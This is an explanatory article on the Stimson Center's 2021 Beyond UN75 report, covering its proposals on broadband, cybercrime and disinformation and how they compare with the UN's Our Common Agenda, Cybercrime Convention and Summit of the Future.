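# Richard Ponzio and the Stimson Center's Beyond UN75 report on digital governance and UN reform

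## The authors, the UN's 75th-anniversary declaration and digital cooperation before 2021

In June 2021, the Stimson Center, a policy research institute in Washington, D.C., released *Beyond UN75*, a report on reforming the United Nations and the wider system of international cooperation. Nine months earlier, world leaders had marked the UN's 75th anniversary by adopting a declaration of twelve commitments. The report's authors, Richard Ponzio, Cristina Petcu, Joris Larik and Banou Arjomand, proposed reforms under each commitment in turn and ended with a plan for a world summit in 2023. The seventh commitment concerns digital cooperation, the UN's term for joint work by governments, companies and civil society on internet access, online safety and the rules for digital technology.

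Ponzio directs Stimson's Global Governance, Justice and Security Program. He worked in peacebuilding before turning to digital questions. His speaker's biography for WISH, a Qatari health conference, lists UN postings in Afghanistan, Bosnia, Kosovo and Sierra Leone, among other places, and work at the US State Department, where he coordinated the New Silk Road initiative for Afghanistan and its neighbours. According to the Global Institute, he directed the Albright-Gambari Commission from 2014 to 2016. Madeleine Albright, a former US secretary of state, and Ibrahim Gambari, a former Nigerian foreign minister, led this international panel on global governance.

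Petcu and Arjomand were researchers in his programme, and Larik was its senior adviser. William Durch, a Stimson fellow, edited the text. The same five people had led the work on the Stimson Center's *UN 2.0* (2020), a set of ten reform proposals.

Qatar helped to pay for both reports, whose acknowledgements thank the Qatari state for "generous financial support" of Ponzio's programme without giving a sum. Qatar's UN ambassador, Alya Ahmed bin Saif Al-Thani, also co-led the negotiations on the declaration with Sweden's ambassador, Anna-Karin Eneström. The executive summary of *UN 2.0* opens with a statement that the two ambassadors sent to the authors on 17 June 2020, while the declaration was still under discussion. None of this shows that Qatar shaped the recommendations. But the praise for the ambassadors' skill in Stimson's two accounts of the negotiation should carry less weight, because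 the accounts come from a programme with ties to one of them.

### The UN75 Declaration

In June 2019, the General Assembly asked for a political declaration that would be "concise, substantive, forward-looking, and unifying". The ambassadors held their first consultation in February 2020, and within weeks the pandemic pushed the talks online. *UN 2.0*, which draws on interviews with UN missions, reports that some governments argued that a text negotiated at a distance should contain nothing new or contentious. The Assembly had also adopted a temporary "silence procedure", under which its president circulated a draft that passed unless a state objected before a deadline of at least 72 hours. Critics saw this as a kind of veto for every state. Several interviewees expected a largely commemorative document.

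The first full draft of the declaration, dated 15 May 2020, was just under four pages long and went further than many had expected. It already had twelve areas for action. Governments then argued over Security Council reform, climate, women's rights, human rights and the role of civil society, amid rivalry between the United States and China. Civil society groups wanted bolder reforms than most delegations would accept, and some diplomats told them it was the wrong time.

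Neither of Stimson's accounts lists digital technology among these disputes. *UN 2.0* quoted the central passage on it from the draft, and the final text kept that passage word for word. This may be because there was real agreement, or only because the passage required so little of anyone.

The General Assembly adopted the UN75 Declaration on 21 September 2020. Member states promised to leave no one behind, protect the planet, promote peace and prevent conflicts, abide by international law, place women and girls at the centre, build trust, improve digital cooperation, upgrade the UN, ensure sustainable financing, boost partnerships, listen to and work with youth, and be prepared for future crises. The Stimson report's opening page misdates the adoption to 2021, but the report gives the correct date a few pages later.

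In Commitment 7, a single paragraph, governments recognised that digital technologies had transformed society, and that improper or malicious use could deepen divisions, make people less secure, undermine human rights and worsen inequality. They agreed that a shared vision of the digital future, and work on "digital trust and security", must remain a priority. Their firmest statement was on access: "We must ensure safe and affordable digital access for all." They also offered the UN as a platform where all stakeholders can discuss these matters. The paragraph has no target, date or budget, and it makes no particular body responsible for carrying it out. It also leaves open what action it requires, which Ponzio and his co-authors set out to specify under the seventh heading of their report.

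Governments included one instruction with a deadline in the declaration, asking the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to report back before the end of the Assembly's 75th session, in September 2021, with recommendations for advancing "our common agenda". Guterres titled his report "Our Common Agenda". At a follow-up meeting in December 2020, the European Union urged him to be "bold and frank". The Stimson Center timed its own report for June 2021, early enough to offer him ideas.

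He could also draw on the Global Conversation, which a special UN office ran during 2020 through a survey of 1.5 million people and more than 3,500 organised dialogues. In the final results, participants' top short-term wish was for basic services such as health care, education and clean water. In an early batch of about 40,000 survey responses, climate and the environment were by far the most common long-term worry, and new technology was one of several concerns further down the list.

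### The UN's digital work up to March 2021

Before Commitment 7, UN bodies were already dealing with digital matters in two lines of work, one on security between states and the other on nearly everything else.

The older line of work began in 2004, when the UN set up its first Group of Governmental Experts on the behaviour of states in cyberspace. Such groups are small panels of government-appointed specialists who try to agree on norms, which are standards of conduct that states accept without signing a treaty. More groups followed, and the General Assembly adopted the 2015 group's report. In 2018 the UN added the Open-ended Working Group, which every member state could join and which also heard views from outside government.

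The two formats reflected a disagreement between the United States and Russia. According to the Stimson report, the United States wanted states to follow the recommendations the expert groups had already made, and asked for another such group. Russia favoured the wider forum and promoted "cyber-sovereignty", broadly the idea that each state should control the internet within its own borders. Because Russia supported both broader participation and more state control, it is hard to call either side simply the more open one.

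In March 2021, after two years of talks, all 193 member states accepted the working group's final report. According to the Stimson Center, this was the first time a UN process open to every country had reached unanimous agreement on international cybersecurity. Ponzio and his colleagues counted the agreement among the year's encouraging signs, but two pages later they titled their passage on state-sponsored hacking "A Global Battlefield with No Rules of Engagement". The two judgments are compatible because the states had accepted a set of norms with no court or fixed penalty for governments that broke them.

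Secretary-General Guterres created the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which brought together people from governments, companies, civil society and the technical community. Its 2019 report made eleven recommendations, on subjects ranging from economic inclusion and human rights to how countries cooperate on digital matters. The panel found that technology had moved faster than the arrangements for governing it, a diagnosis that *UN 2.0* cites. In 2020 Guterres issued a digital roadmap for carrying out the panel's advice, on subjects including internet connectivity, human rights, and trust and security. *Beyond UN75* calls this plan "essential to advancing the UN75 Declaration", and its own proposals add to a programme that the UN had already adopted.

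Some of the practical work took place outside the UN. The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, founded in 2015, helps governments and companies share know-how on fighting cybercrime. By mid-2020 it had 86 partners, including the United States. Two think tanks, The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies and the EastWest Institute, started the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace in 2017. The commission published proposed norms for states and private actors in November 2019. The Alliance for Affordable Internet, a coalition of governments, businesses and civil society groups, issued a policy framework for rural broadband in March 2020.

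### What Ponzio's team had already proposed

Ponzio's interest in the subject goes back to the Albright-Gambari Commission, whose 2015 report, *Confronting the Crisis of Global Governance*, treated cybersecurity as a problem for international institutions. Five years later, *UN 2.0* reviewed the commission's advice. It credited the UN's principles for responsible state behaviour with some progress towards common cybersecurity standards, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise with helping states build their skills.

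In 2018 the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, found that many countries still lacked the knowledge to apply cybercrime laws, write national security strategies or run computer emergency response teams, which respond to attacks as they happen. In *UN 2.0* the Stimson team put the cost of cybercrime at almost $600 billion a year, or 0.8 per cent of world output, and made a proposal in three connected parts.

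First, a standby roster of cybercrime experts would help countries that could not build these capabilities alone. A network of regional cybercrime centres, affiliated with the UN, would manage the roster and let poorer states pool equipment and information. The model was the European Cybercrime Centre at Europol, the EU's police agency. The UN would also run a worldwide campaign for "cyber hygiene", the everyday habits that keep a user's accounts and data safe.

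The scheme's rationale is that attackers can work from the country with the weakest enforcement and reach victims anywhere, so states with good cyber police also benefit from training the police of others. This is a sensible argument for sharing expertise, but it is weaker when the attacker is a government or has a government's protection, because training does not make a state willing to investigate itself. The authors also wrote that the benefits of a hygiene campaign would "easily outweigh the limited costs", but the chapter contains no estimate of either.

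All three parts returned in 2021. The cybersecurity recommendation is worded identically in both years' executive summaries. The fuller text changed slightly, assigning the hygiene campaign to governments and the technology industry instead of the UN. The main digital addition was a recommendation on broadband access, especially in rural areas, which had no counterpart among the ten proposals of 2020.

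The cybersecurity proposal was one of several that the 2021 summary repeated from *UN 2.0*. Six of the summary's twelve headline proposals had appeared there in the same or nearly the same form, including a stronger peacebuilding council, a UN network of parliamentarians and a larger role for the G20 group of major economies. *UN 2.0* had also called for a world summit by September 2023. Think tanks often repeat a proposal until a government takes it up, so there was nothing improper in the reuse. But the digital recommendation of 2021 was older than the commitment it was meant to fulfil, and the 2021 report had put an existing idea under a new heading.

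### Three ideas from Guterres

The larger change between the two reports was in their framing. In July 2020, the month after *UN 2.0* appeared, Guterres used the annual Nelson Mandela lecture to call for a new social contract and a new global deal. In September he also called for networked multilateralism. *Beyond UN75* acknowledges that none of the three phrases is in the UN75 Declaration, but its authors thought them implicit there and built a chapter around them.

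The *new social contract* is the long-term aim. Guterres wanted a new understanding between people, governments, companies and civil society that would tackle the causes of inequality through fair taxation, universal benefits and wider opportunity. Ponzio and his colleagues drew on the literature about the idea to highlight basic social protection, access to education and the rebuilding of trust in public institutions.

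The *new global deal* is the working plan for getting there. It involves sharing power, wealth and opportunities more fairly between and within countries, including by giving developing countries a larger voice in international institutions. The name recalls Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal of the 1930s, although the authors conceded that the UN has far less spending power than the US government.

The method is *networked and inclusive multilateralism*. "Networked" means that the UN, the international banks, regional organisations and trading blocs should work together more closely, and "inclusive" means that cities, companies, parliaments and civil society should share the work and some of the power.

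The third idea matters most for digital policy. In support of it, the Stimson report pointed out that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft had a combined market value of more than $7 trillion in 2020, more than Japan's annual output. A forum made up only of governments would leave out the firms that run much of the internet. The High-level Panel had been an attempt to include such firms, and the last sentence of commitment 7 also allows for them by offering a platform for all stakeholders. Including them is a modest step, however, and neither the commitment nor the concept settles what obligations a company would have to the other participants.

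## What the report proposed on internet access, cybercrime and disinformation

Ponzio and his co-authors gave Commitment 7 three pages. They described the efforts under way before 2021, such as the UN's expert groups and the High-level Panel, then explained what those efforts had left undone, and closed with two recommendations. The middle part is the longest, and nearly all of its figures come from other organisations.

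### The problems and the evidence for them

The first concern in *Beyond UN75* was that attackers in cyberspace are rarely held accountable. The Stimson Center counted 130 major cyberattacks in 2020, of which 68 were "perpetrated by or against government officials or institutions". Both numbers come from a list of significant incidents maintained by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. Such a list covers only attacks that became public and that its compilers thought important. The figure of 68 also combines attacks by governments with attacks against them, so it does not show how many attacks governments carried out.

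Beyond UN75 cited a September 2020 phishing campaign in which alleged Russian hackers targeted NATO and allied states and created a backdoor into NATO systems. It predicted that the perpetrators would never be convicted, because few international tools exist for investigating and prosecuting state actors.

A chart in the chapter shows losses from cybercrime rising from $300 billion in 2013 to $522.5 billion in 2018 and $945 billion in 2020. The figures come from *The Hidden Costs of Cybercrime*, a study McAfee published in December 2020. McAfee sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in large numbers. Any total is also partly guesswork because victims often don't disclose their losses. Some of the steep rise after 2018 may reflect a change in what the researchers counted.

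The authors also wrote that many countries had cybercrime laws, but that tracing an attacker takes time and police have other priorities. Internationally, they saw no major legal innovation since the Budapest Convention, the 2001 Council of Europe treaty under which states outlaw a common set of computer crimes and help each other investigate them. Fewer than seventy countries belonged to it. Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*, which dates from the early 2020s, counts 68, including 20 from outside the Council of Europe, such as the United States, Japan and Australia. But it describes the treaty as the accepted agreement in practice and a model for many national and regional laws, so a country could have similar rules without being a member.

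On misinformation, *Beyond UN75* says that social media companies had begun to flag false claims about the pandemic but had been slow, "most likely" because misinformation is profitable. It cites an estimate by the Global Disinformation Index, a research group, that advertising on misinformation websites made $235 million in 2019, almost $87 million of it from Google ads. The profit motive may well be real, but this estimate is weak evidence for it. The group published the estimate in September 2019, so it cannot be a full count for that year. It also covers advertising on websites, while the report's claim is about how quickly social media companies act on posts. And $87 million is a small sum for a company of Google's size.

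Using statistics from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), Beyond UN75 reported that 4 billion people, about 51 per cent of the world, were online in 2019. A year earlier, the same team had published a slightly higher ITU estimate of 53.6 per cent. The share was 86 per cent in developed states, 44 per cent in developing states and 27 per cent in landlocked developing states. According to UNICEF, the UN children's agency, only 6 per cent of people aged 25 or younger in low-income countries had internet access at home, against 87 per cent in high-income countries. During the pandemic, internet access decided who could go to school, and the report put the number of children without proper access to education at around 463 million.

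In a last paragraph, Beyond UN75 warned that market forces were pushing technologies with troubling social effects, including harm to children's wellbeing and "the commodification of the users themselves". The paragraph contains no data, and its only advice is caution about adopting new technology without question.

### Broadband and a network against cybercrime

The first recommendation was to "accelerate access to broadband connectivity, especially in rural areas". The authors noted that most people without internet access lived in the countryside, in developing states or both, and that the pandemic had moved much work and schooling online. They pointed to a new initiative by the ITU, infrastructure companies and service providers to speed up access by bringing public and private bodies together. The initiative would also support a collection of case studies from which officials could learn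 how to direct resources and remove obstacles.

*Beyond UN75* set no target for coverage or price and did not say who should pay for connections in places with few customers. In effect, it endorsed work the ITU had already begun.

The second recommendation was the team's 2020 proposal for regional cybercrime centres, expert rosters and a "cyber hygiene" campaign. In 2021 the authors noted that the police organisations Interpol and Europol both had cybercrime divisions, but that worldwide efforts still lacked coordination. For the campaign, they cited an advice page by Norton, another security software brand.

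Beyond UN75 also named places where governments could take the scheme forward. The World Economic Forum could host informal talks with companies, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise and the UN's Ad Hoc Committee on cybercrime could advance cooperation between states.

Suppose that criminals encrypt a public hospital's records and demand money for the key, a ransomware attack, in a country with no computer emergency response team. Through the network, the health ministry could call the regional centre, which would find specialists on the roster. They could isolate the infected machines, preserve the logs for investigators, and ask whether a neighbouring country had found a way to unlock files encrypted by the same software. Better security habits among the staff might have stopped the attack when the first suspicious email arrived.

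Even this assumes a faster service than Beyond UN75 described. The report presented the roster mainly as a way for countries to build skills over time, and it specified no budget or response time for it.

The network would do less against the criminals. Specialists might trace an attack to a server abroad, but they could not force a company there to hand over its records or the local police to arrest anyone. That would take a treaty or a willing government. Better evidence would make attribution (establishing who was behind an attack) easier, but no body in the scheme could issue a finding that other states had to accept. If the criminals worked for a foreign government or under its protection, the investigation would probably stop once it needed that government's help.

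### Disinformation and open data

Beyond UN75 made its recommendation on misinformation in the chapter on trust, which precedes the digital chapter. It urged governments to counter a growing "disinfodemic" while respecting free expression, privacy and access to information. It called on them to strengthen their systems for sharing information, check official information and store it in public databases, and adopt policies that give people access to legislation and other official documents. It also called on international institutions to provide more technical help to governments drafting rules, and on donors to invest in the work.

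Most of these measures supply reliable information without removing false information. This lowers the risk of censorship, which is an advantage in a recommendation addressed to every government. The measures are less useful where the government itself spreads false information. Beyond UN75 complained that heads of state had spread misleading accounts of the coronavirus against the advice of their own scientists. It also cited a UNESCO survey that found access-to-information laws in 127 countries but incomplete implementation, so more laws of this kind may change little.

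The report's first annex includes another digital idea, from a series of roundtables between UN missions and experts. Participants wanted the public to have more open digital information, data and content, and took as their model the International Criminal Court's legal tools database, a free collection of legal documents that users accessed more than seven million times in 2020. The proposal is one sentence long and does not specify who would run or pay for such a service.

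### Problems without a remedy

The digital chapter's two recommendations address internet access and the weakness of police and technical teams in poorer states, but not the profits of platforms or attackers who work for governments. On misinformation, *Beyond UN75* says only that responsibility for policing it "needs further discussion and legal clarification", without saying who should hold that discussion.

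The omission of state attackers is striking because Beyond UN75 was bolder about corruption. Its trust chapter proposed an International Anti-Corruption Court for cases that national courts are "unable or unwilling" to prosecute. The cybercrime network would help states that are unable to act, but the report proposed nothing for those that are unwilling. The authors may have thought a court for cyberattacks unrealistic, since governments had only just agreed on voluntary norms, but they did not make that argument.

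The modest recommendations can be defended, but only as a useful start. Governments can agree on training and cables far more easily than on who is to blame, and the Secretary-General's digital roadmap already covered some of what the chapter left out. However, Beyond UN75 had presented the lack of accountability as a major challenge in its own right.

Published responses to the report have mostly focused on other topics. Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for a UN parliament, wrote about the report's proposals for new UN offices and councils and its plan for a summit. The report's editor and two of its authors later revisited their wider reform programme in *Just Security and Global Governance* (Durch, Larik and Ponzio, 2025). They found the state of the world "even more daunting" than when they made their recommendations in early 2020.

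### Internet access in 2026

In November 2026 the ITU (2026) estimated that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, were online, over 2 billion more than in the Stimson report's figures for 2019. About 2 billion people remain offline. The gap between urban and rural areas has narrowed, but 82 per cent of urban residents use the internet, compared with only 63 per cent of rural residents. The gap by income is wider, with 93 per cent of people online in high-income countries and 32 per cent in low-income ones.

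Missing infrastructure explains less of why people are offline than the 2021 recommendation might suggest. About 97 per cent of people live within reach of at least a 3G mobile signal, so most of those who are offline already have coverage, even if it is slow. Many cannot afford to use it. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1 per cent of average income, roughly three times the usual target of 2 per cent. Only 57 per cent of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone. ITU officials also stress digital skills, which *Beyond UN75* mentioned more as a benefit of getting online than as a condition for it.

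Connection quality also differs, with 5G networks covering 86 per cent of people in high-income countries and 4 per cent in low-income ones. The general trend in internet access matches the report's proposals, but there is no reason to credit the report for it, because internet use was already rising and the ITU had its own programmes.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Cybercrime law has changed more than internet access since the report. In December 2024, the General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which was negotiated in the Ad Hoc Committee that the Stimson report had recommended as a venue. The Assembly created the committee in December 2019, eighteen months before the report, and states negotiated from 2022 to 2024, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*. Seventy-two states signed the convention when it opened for signature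 in Hanoi in October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. It enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

The convention's two main purposes are to commit states to cooperate against certain crimes committed through computer systems and to let them share electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. In the hospital case, investigators could use it to request server records from another member state, which the Stimson network could not have done. A conference of member states will also work to strengthen national capacities. This overlaps with the purpose of the regional centres, but a periodic meeting of diplomats cannot replace a standing roster of specialists.

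Human rights groups also worry about the sharing of evidence. Some governments treat criticism or protest as a serious crime and could ask other countries for data about the people involved. The convention largely leaves safeguards to each state, including those with poor human rights records.

One reply is that the treaty could have been far worse. Russia, which initiated it, wanted it to cover extremism, subversion and "discrediting the authorities", but the final text deals with crimes such as hacking and fraud, according to the title of Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism,' 'subversion'*. Another is that many countries need the help. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network, saw "genuine opportunities" for them in a shared platform for cooperation. These points are fair, but neither fully answers the objection, because the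 treaty's provisions on evidence reach well beyond the short list of offences that states must outlaw at home.

Governments have kept signing the cybercrime convention. Colombia, Germany and Estonia signed between April and June 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists India, Norway and three smaller states as signing in late September. A Russian prosecution official put the total at 95 by 8 October, according to *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam. The United States stayed away from the signing in Hanoi but did not rule out joining later.

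Ratification, which makes the treaty binding on a state, has gone more slowly. Qatar ratified first, and the Dutch Treaty Database shows that Azerbaijan followed on 15 April 2026 and Vietnam two days later. Vietnam opted out of the clause on settling disputes through arbitration or the International Court of Justice and, according to the same database, declared that the treaty takes effect there only through domestic law. Russia planned to submit the treaty to its parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations.

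States are still arguing over who may attend the conference that will oversee the treaty. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe a January 2026 session where states failed to agree on rules for civil society groups. States disagree about how long accreditation should last, when groups may speak, and whether groups may refer to the situation in a particular country. A ban on naming countries would make it hard to report abuse of the treaty and would fall well short of the inclusive multilateralism that the Stimson authors had hoped for.

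A possible supplementary protocol to the treaty is also contentious. In РАПСИ's *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026), a Russian legal news report, a foreign ministry official announced that negotiations on the protocol would begin in Vienna in January 2027. But Propp (2026) writes in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* that the January meeting will consider whether to negotiate, and sees it as another opening for Russia's "information control agenda".

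The Budapest Convention has continued to grow. It had 82 parties in June 2026, and another 13 states had been invited to join, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Recent members include Benin, Fiji, Rwanda and Sierra Leone, the kind of countries that *Beyond UN75* was meant to help.

UN members still discuss cyberattacks by governments in separate talks. In July 2025 a second Open-ended Working Group agreed to replace the series of temporary groups with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which was due to start work in 2026. States can use it to discuss training for poorer countries as well as norms. But it decides by consensus, so a government accused of an attack can block any collective finding against it.

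## The plan for a world summit and the Secretary-General's Our Common Agenda

The last chapter of *Beyond UN75* discusses how to get governments to agree on reforms. Ponzio and his co-authors expected most of the good ideas in circulation to fail without a negotiation in which governments could debate and adopt them. They therefore proposed a World Summit on Inclusive Global Governance, to be held in New York in September 2023 after two years of preparation.

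### Why one large summit

The main argument for the summit is that a government that loses on one subject can gain on another when many are negotiated together. In talks about a single institution, governments that stand to lose from a change have a strong reason to block it. If poorer states wanted a larger say at the International Monetary Fund and richer ones wanted closer scrutiny of human rights records, each group could block the other in separate talks, but in a joint negotiation each might accept the other's wish in exchange for its own. The Stimson Center team hoped that such trades would make the summit acceptable to the five permanent members of the Security Council and allow progress on subjects that had been stuck for decades, such as reform of the Council itself.

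*Beyond UN75* also predicted that a summit would attract press coverage and give reformers a common date to work towards. Its model was the 2005 World Summit, which led to the UN's peacebuilding bodies and Human Rights Council. The report advised against waiting for the UN's 80th anniversary in 2025, partly because the 2024 US presidential election might go badly for international cooperation.

### The ten steps

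An under-secretary-general, in place by October 2021, would lead a small team in the UN Secretariat, with a publicity plan from the first day. Four preparatory committees would do most of the negotiating, each meeting for about two weeks on a different continent. The proposed meetings were in Brussels in February 2022, Bogotá that June, Seoul that October and Addis Ababa in June 2023. Two ambassadors, one from a developing and one from a developed country, would chair the work on each theme. To keep the final document manageable, members would rank proposals by desirability, likely effect, urgency, cost and feasibility, and keep about eight to ten per theme, which would still have left 40 to 50 reforms across the five themes.

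Alongside each committee, civil society groups would hold a regional forum and an online debate. Like the groups that campaigned for the International Criminal Court in 1998, they could publish a daily newsletter, give briefings to delegations and place members on some of them. An Eminent Advisors Council of former leaders and public intellectuals would try to balance national interests against the common good. Ambassadors would meet experts off the record before each committee met.

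Under the plan, young people would meet in Doha during the World Cup in December 2022, and a financing meeting would be held there in February 2023 to seek money for the reforms. Parliamentarians would meet in New York shortly before the summit. Qatar, where two of these meetings would take place, helped pay for the report.

The remaining steps dealt with the outcome. Each commitment would have a deadline, a target and indicators, like the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The Secretariat would report on progress every year, and a body of governments would recommend corrections. A coalition of civil society groups, companies and sympathetic states would keep pressing for action.

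Digital cooperation had no committee of its own. Four committees would cover peace and humanitarian action, development and recovery from the pandemic, human rights and the rule of law, and climate. A fifth, the Integration Committee, would handle reforms that cut across the whole system. Broadband could have gone to the development committee, cyberattacks to the peace committee and disinformation to the human rights committee, or all three to the Integration Committee, but the plan did not assign them to any committee. This is odd because the plan twice named cyberattacks among the dangers that made a summit necessary. It also fits badly with the argument about bargaining, because a subject without its own negotiators has nobody to make trades on its behalf.

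### What Guterres proposed

Guterres presented his own report, *Our Common Agenda* (United Nations, 2021), to the General Assembly on 10 September 2021, according to IISD (2021), a research institute that follows UN negotiations. In it, he too called for a summit in September 2023, the Summit of the Future. Before the summit, a High-level Advisory Board led by former heads of state or government would report on which "global public goods" most needed better governance. These are things, such as peace or a stable climate, that benefit everyone and that no state can secure alone.

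Guterres suggested seven tracks for the summit, including one on digital technology. In that track, governments, companies, civil society and the UN would agree on a Global Digital Compact, a set of shared principles. He said the compact might cover connecting people who are still offline, keeping the internet from fragmenting, giving people options over how others use their data, applying human rights online, and setting accountability criteria for discrimination and misleading content. It could also cover the regulation of artificial intelligence.

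| Subject | The Stimson report, June 2021 | Our Common Agenda, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Summit | World Summit on Inclusive Global Governance, September 2023 | Summit of the Future, September 2023 |
| Advisers | Eminent Advisors Council, working alongside the negotiations | High-level Advisory Board, reporting before the summit |
| Digital technology at the summit | No theme of its own | A separate track leading to a Global Digital Compact |
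| Internet access | Faster rural broadband, with no target | Universal access by 2030, as a basic human right |
| Cyberattacks | Regional cybercrime centres, expert rosters and a hygiene campaign | A ban on cyberattacks against civilian infrastructure |
| Misinformation | Verified public databases and access-to-information policies | A global code of conduct for public information |

The two plans are most alike on procedure. On digital policy, Guterres was more ambitious. He complained that large technology companies had become "arbiters of difficult social questions" without matching responsibilities, and he put accountability for misleading content on the agenda. But he was less practical about poorer countries' defences and did not adopt the Stimson team's proposed regional centres or roster.

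### Did the Stimson report influence him?

The report had little time to influence *Our Common Agenda*. Ponzio's team published it in the second half of June, and the official text of *Our Common Agenda* is dated 5 August. Guterres's staff must have kept editing after that, because the text mentions a warning that climate scientists issued on 9 August. But Guterres had opened his consultations in October 2020, and the Stimson Center was one contributor among many. The online consultation alone produced more than 520 proposals from over 1,750 participants in 147 countries.

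The best documentary evidence is the UN's *Acknowledgments and selected references*, which lists *UN 2.0*, the team's 2020 report, but not *Beyond UN75*. The UN says that inclusion is not an endorsement and that the list is incomplete, so the omission does not prove that nobody read the later report. *UN 2.0* had already called for a world summit by September 2023, so if the Stimson Center had any part in the summit proposal, it was more likely through that report.

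In September 2020, fifty former world leaders made a similar call for an intergovernmental process to reform the UN's institutions. María Fernanda Espinosa, a former president of the General Assembly, and Danilo Türk, a former president of Slovenia, endorsed the proposed world summit in Arab News' *How to ensure the future we want becomes reality*, which cites the Stimson report. Their support shows that senior UN figures knew of the plan before Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, though not that he acted on it.

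Guterres proposed a summit every two years between the G20, the UN's Economic and Social Council and the heads of the international financial institutions. The closest match in substance predates the 2021 report. In 2015 the Albright-Gambari Commission, which Ponzio directed, recommended that G20 leaders meet all UN members every two years during the Assembly's opening week.

Shared vocabulary is not evidence of influence either, because Ponzio and his colleagues took their three main concepts from Guterres. Their claim to influence is weakest on the Global Digital Compact. ITU's *Digital cooperation is key to Our Common Agenda* connects the compact to the "global commitment for digital cooperation" in the High-level Panel's report, and *Beyond UN75* proposed no such agreement. The record shows at most that the team helped keep the idea of a summit under discussion and that its 2020 report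 reached Guterres's drafters.

### The response and what Ponzio asked for next

The first response from Ponzio's circle came in October 2021 from the two co-chairs of the commission he had directed. In *Our common agenda and the road to 2023*, Albright and Gambari (2021) called Guterres's report "pathbreaking" and urged governments to endorse the 2023 summit before the end of the year. They repeated much of the Stimson plan, including the preparatory committees, people's forums and measurable commitments, and referred readers to *Beyond UN75* for the details.

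Their main reservation was about the UN's Trusteeship Council, which has had no work since 1994. Guterres wanted it to advise on shared resources such as the atmosphere and the high seas, but the two former ministers thought advice would not be enough. They welcomed his plans for the UN's own digital transformation but did not mention the Global Digital Compact.

In March 2022 the Stimson Center (2022) and its partners held a two-day meeting on the summit with UN missions, Secretariat staff and outside experts. In June, Ponzio, Yusuf and colleagues (2022) published a fuller response, *Road to 2023*, which made twenty recommendations and asked governments to adopt a "Pact for the Future" at the summit. They acknowledged that member states had given *Our Common Agenda* a mixed reception. In consultations that February and March, governments had supported the Global Digital Compact but wanted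 more information about several other ideas, including the biennial economic summit.

The team now backed the compact too. The Stimson Center's *Executive Summary* (2022) recommended principles covering a technology's whole life, from its development to access and the protection of rights online, but it placed the compact in a chapter on climate and the global commons. The team's revised plan, cut from ten steps to seven, still had four thematic committees and none for digital technology, although Guterres had given the subject its own track nine months earlier.

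### The Summit of the Future

Governments postponed the summit from 2023. In September 2022 the General Assembly set it for 22 and 23 September 2024, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly Resolution A/RES/76/307* (2022). A summit on the Sustainable Development Goals was already due in September 2023, and competition for leaders' attention probably contributed to the delay. The UN General Assembly's draft decision *Modalities for the Summit of the Future* (2023) shows that even the ministers' preparatory meeting for the postponed summit clashed with the Sustainable Development Goals summit. The new date was six weeks before the US election that the Stimson authors had wanted to avoid.

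The Assembly also decided that governments would negotiate the Pact for the Future themselves and agree on it by consensus before the summit. *Beyond UN75* had warned that talks among governments alone would probably end in minor adjustments. There were no preparatory committees on four continents. Germany and Namibia led the negotiations. Civil society groups held a conference in Nairobi in May 2024 and sent more than 10,000 representatives to the "Action Days" before the summit.

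Governments had the most trouble with climate, disarmament, international finance and human rights in the final weeks of negotiations. On the first day of the summit, Russia introduced an amendment declaring that the UN "shall not intervene" in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. According to Global Policy UN Watch's *Down to the wire* (2024), the African Group moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and a large majority agreed. Governments then adopted the pact by consensus, with the Global Digital Compact and a Declaration on Future Generations as annexes. The pact contains 56 actions, slightly more than the 40 to 50 that the Stimson plan would have allowed.

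### What governments promised in the Global Digital Compact

Guterres had developed the compact in a UN policy brief, *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), which covered closing the digital divide, making the online space open and safe, and governing artificial intelligence. Sweden and Zambia then led the negotiations. The final text has five objectives, adding the digital economy and data governance to those three areas.

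The Global Digital Compact's most concrete commitments are on access. Governments promised to develop targets for universal and affordable connectivity by 2030, find new ways to pay for connecting the 2.6 billion people then offline, and connect all schools and hospitals to the internet. They also promised not to impose internet shutdowns. They called on technology companies and social media platforms to be more open about how their systems moderate and recommend content. They asked the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up a working group on data that would include people from outside government.

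The access commitments go further than the broadband recommendation in *Beyond UN75*. The passage on platforms addresses a problem that *Beyond UN75* had left open, but companies can ignore its call for openness without penalty. The compact does not create regional cybercrime centres or an expert roster, and states dealt with cybercrime in separate treaty negotiations. Governments will review the compact during the Assembly's 2027–28 session.

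### Ponzio's assessment

Shortly after the summit, Ponzio, in *The UN's New Pact for the Future*, called the agreements "hard-fought" and "imperfect" and hoped they would lead to larger reforms. In a Just Security podcast interview, *Key Trends and Takeaways from the 2024 U.N. General Assembly's High-Level Week* (2024), he began to call the meeting historic, then corrected himself to "significant milestone". He valued the biennial economic summit, the detailed passages on the Security Council and the compact's new bodies on artificial intelligence.

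He was disappointed that negotiators had weakened the language on the environment and removed an action on transferring technology to developing countries. They had also dropped the name of Guterres's "Emergency Platform" for responding to global shocks but kept parts of the idea.

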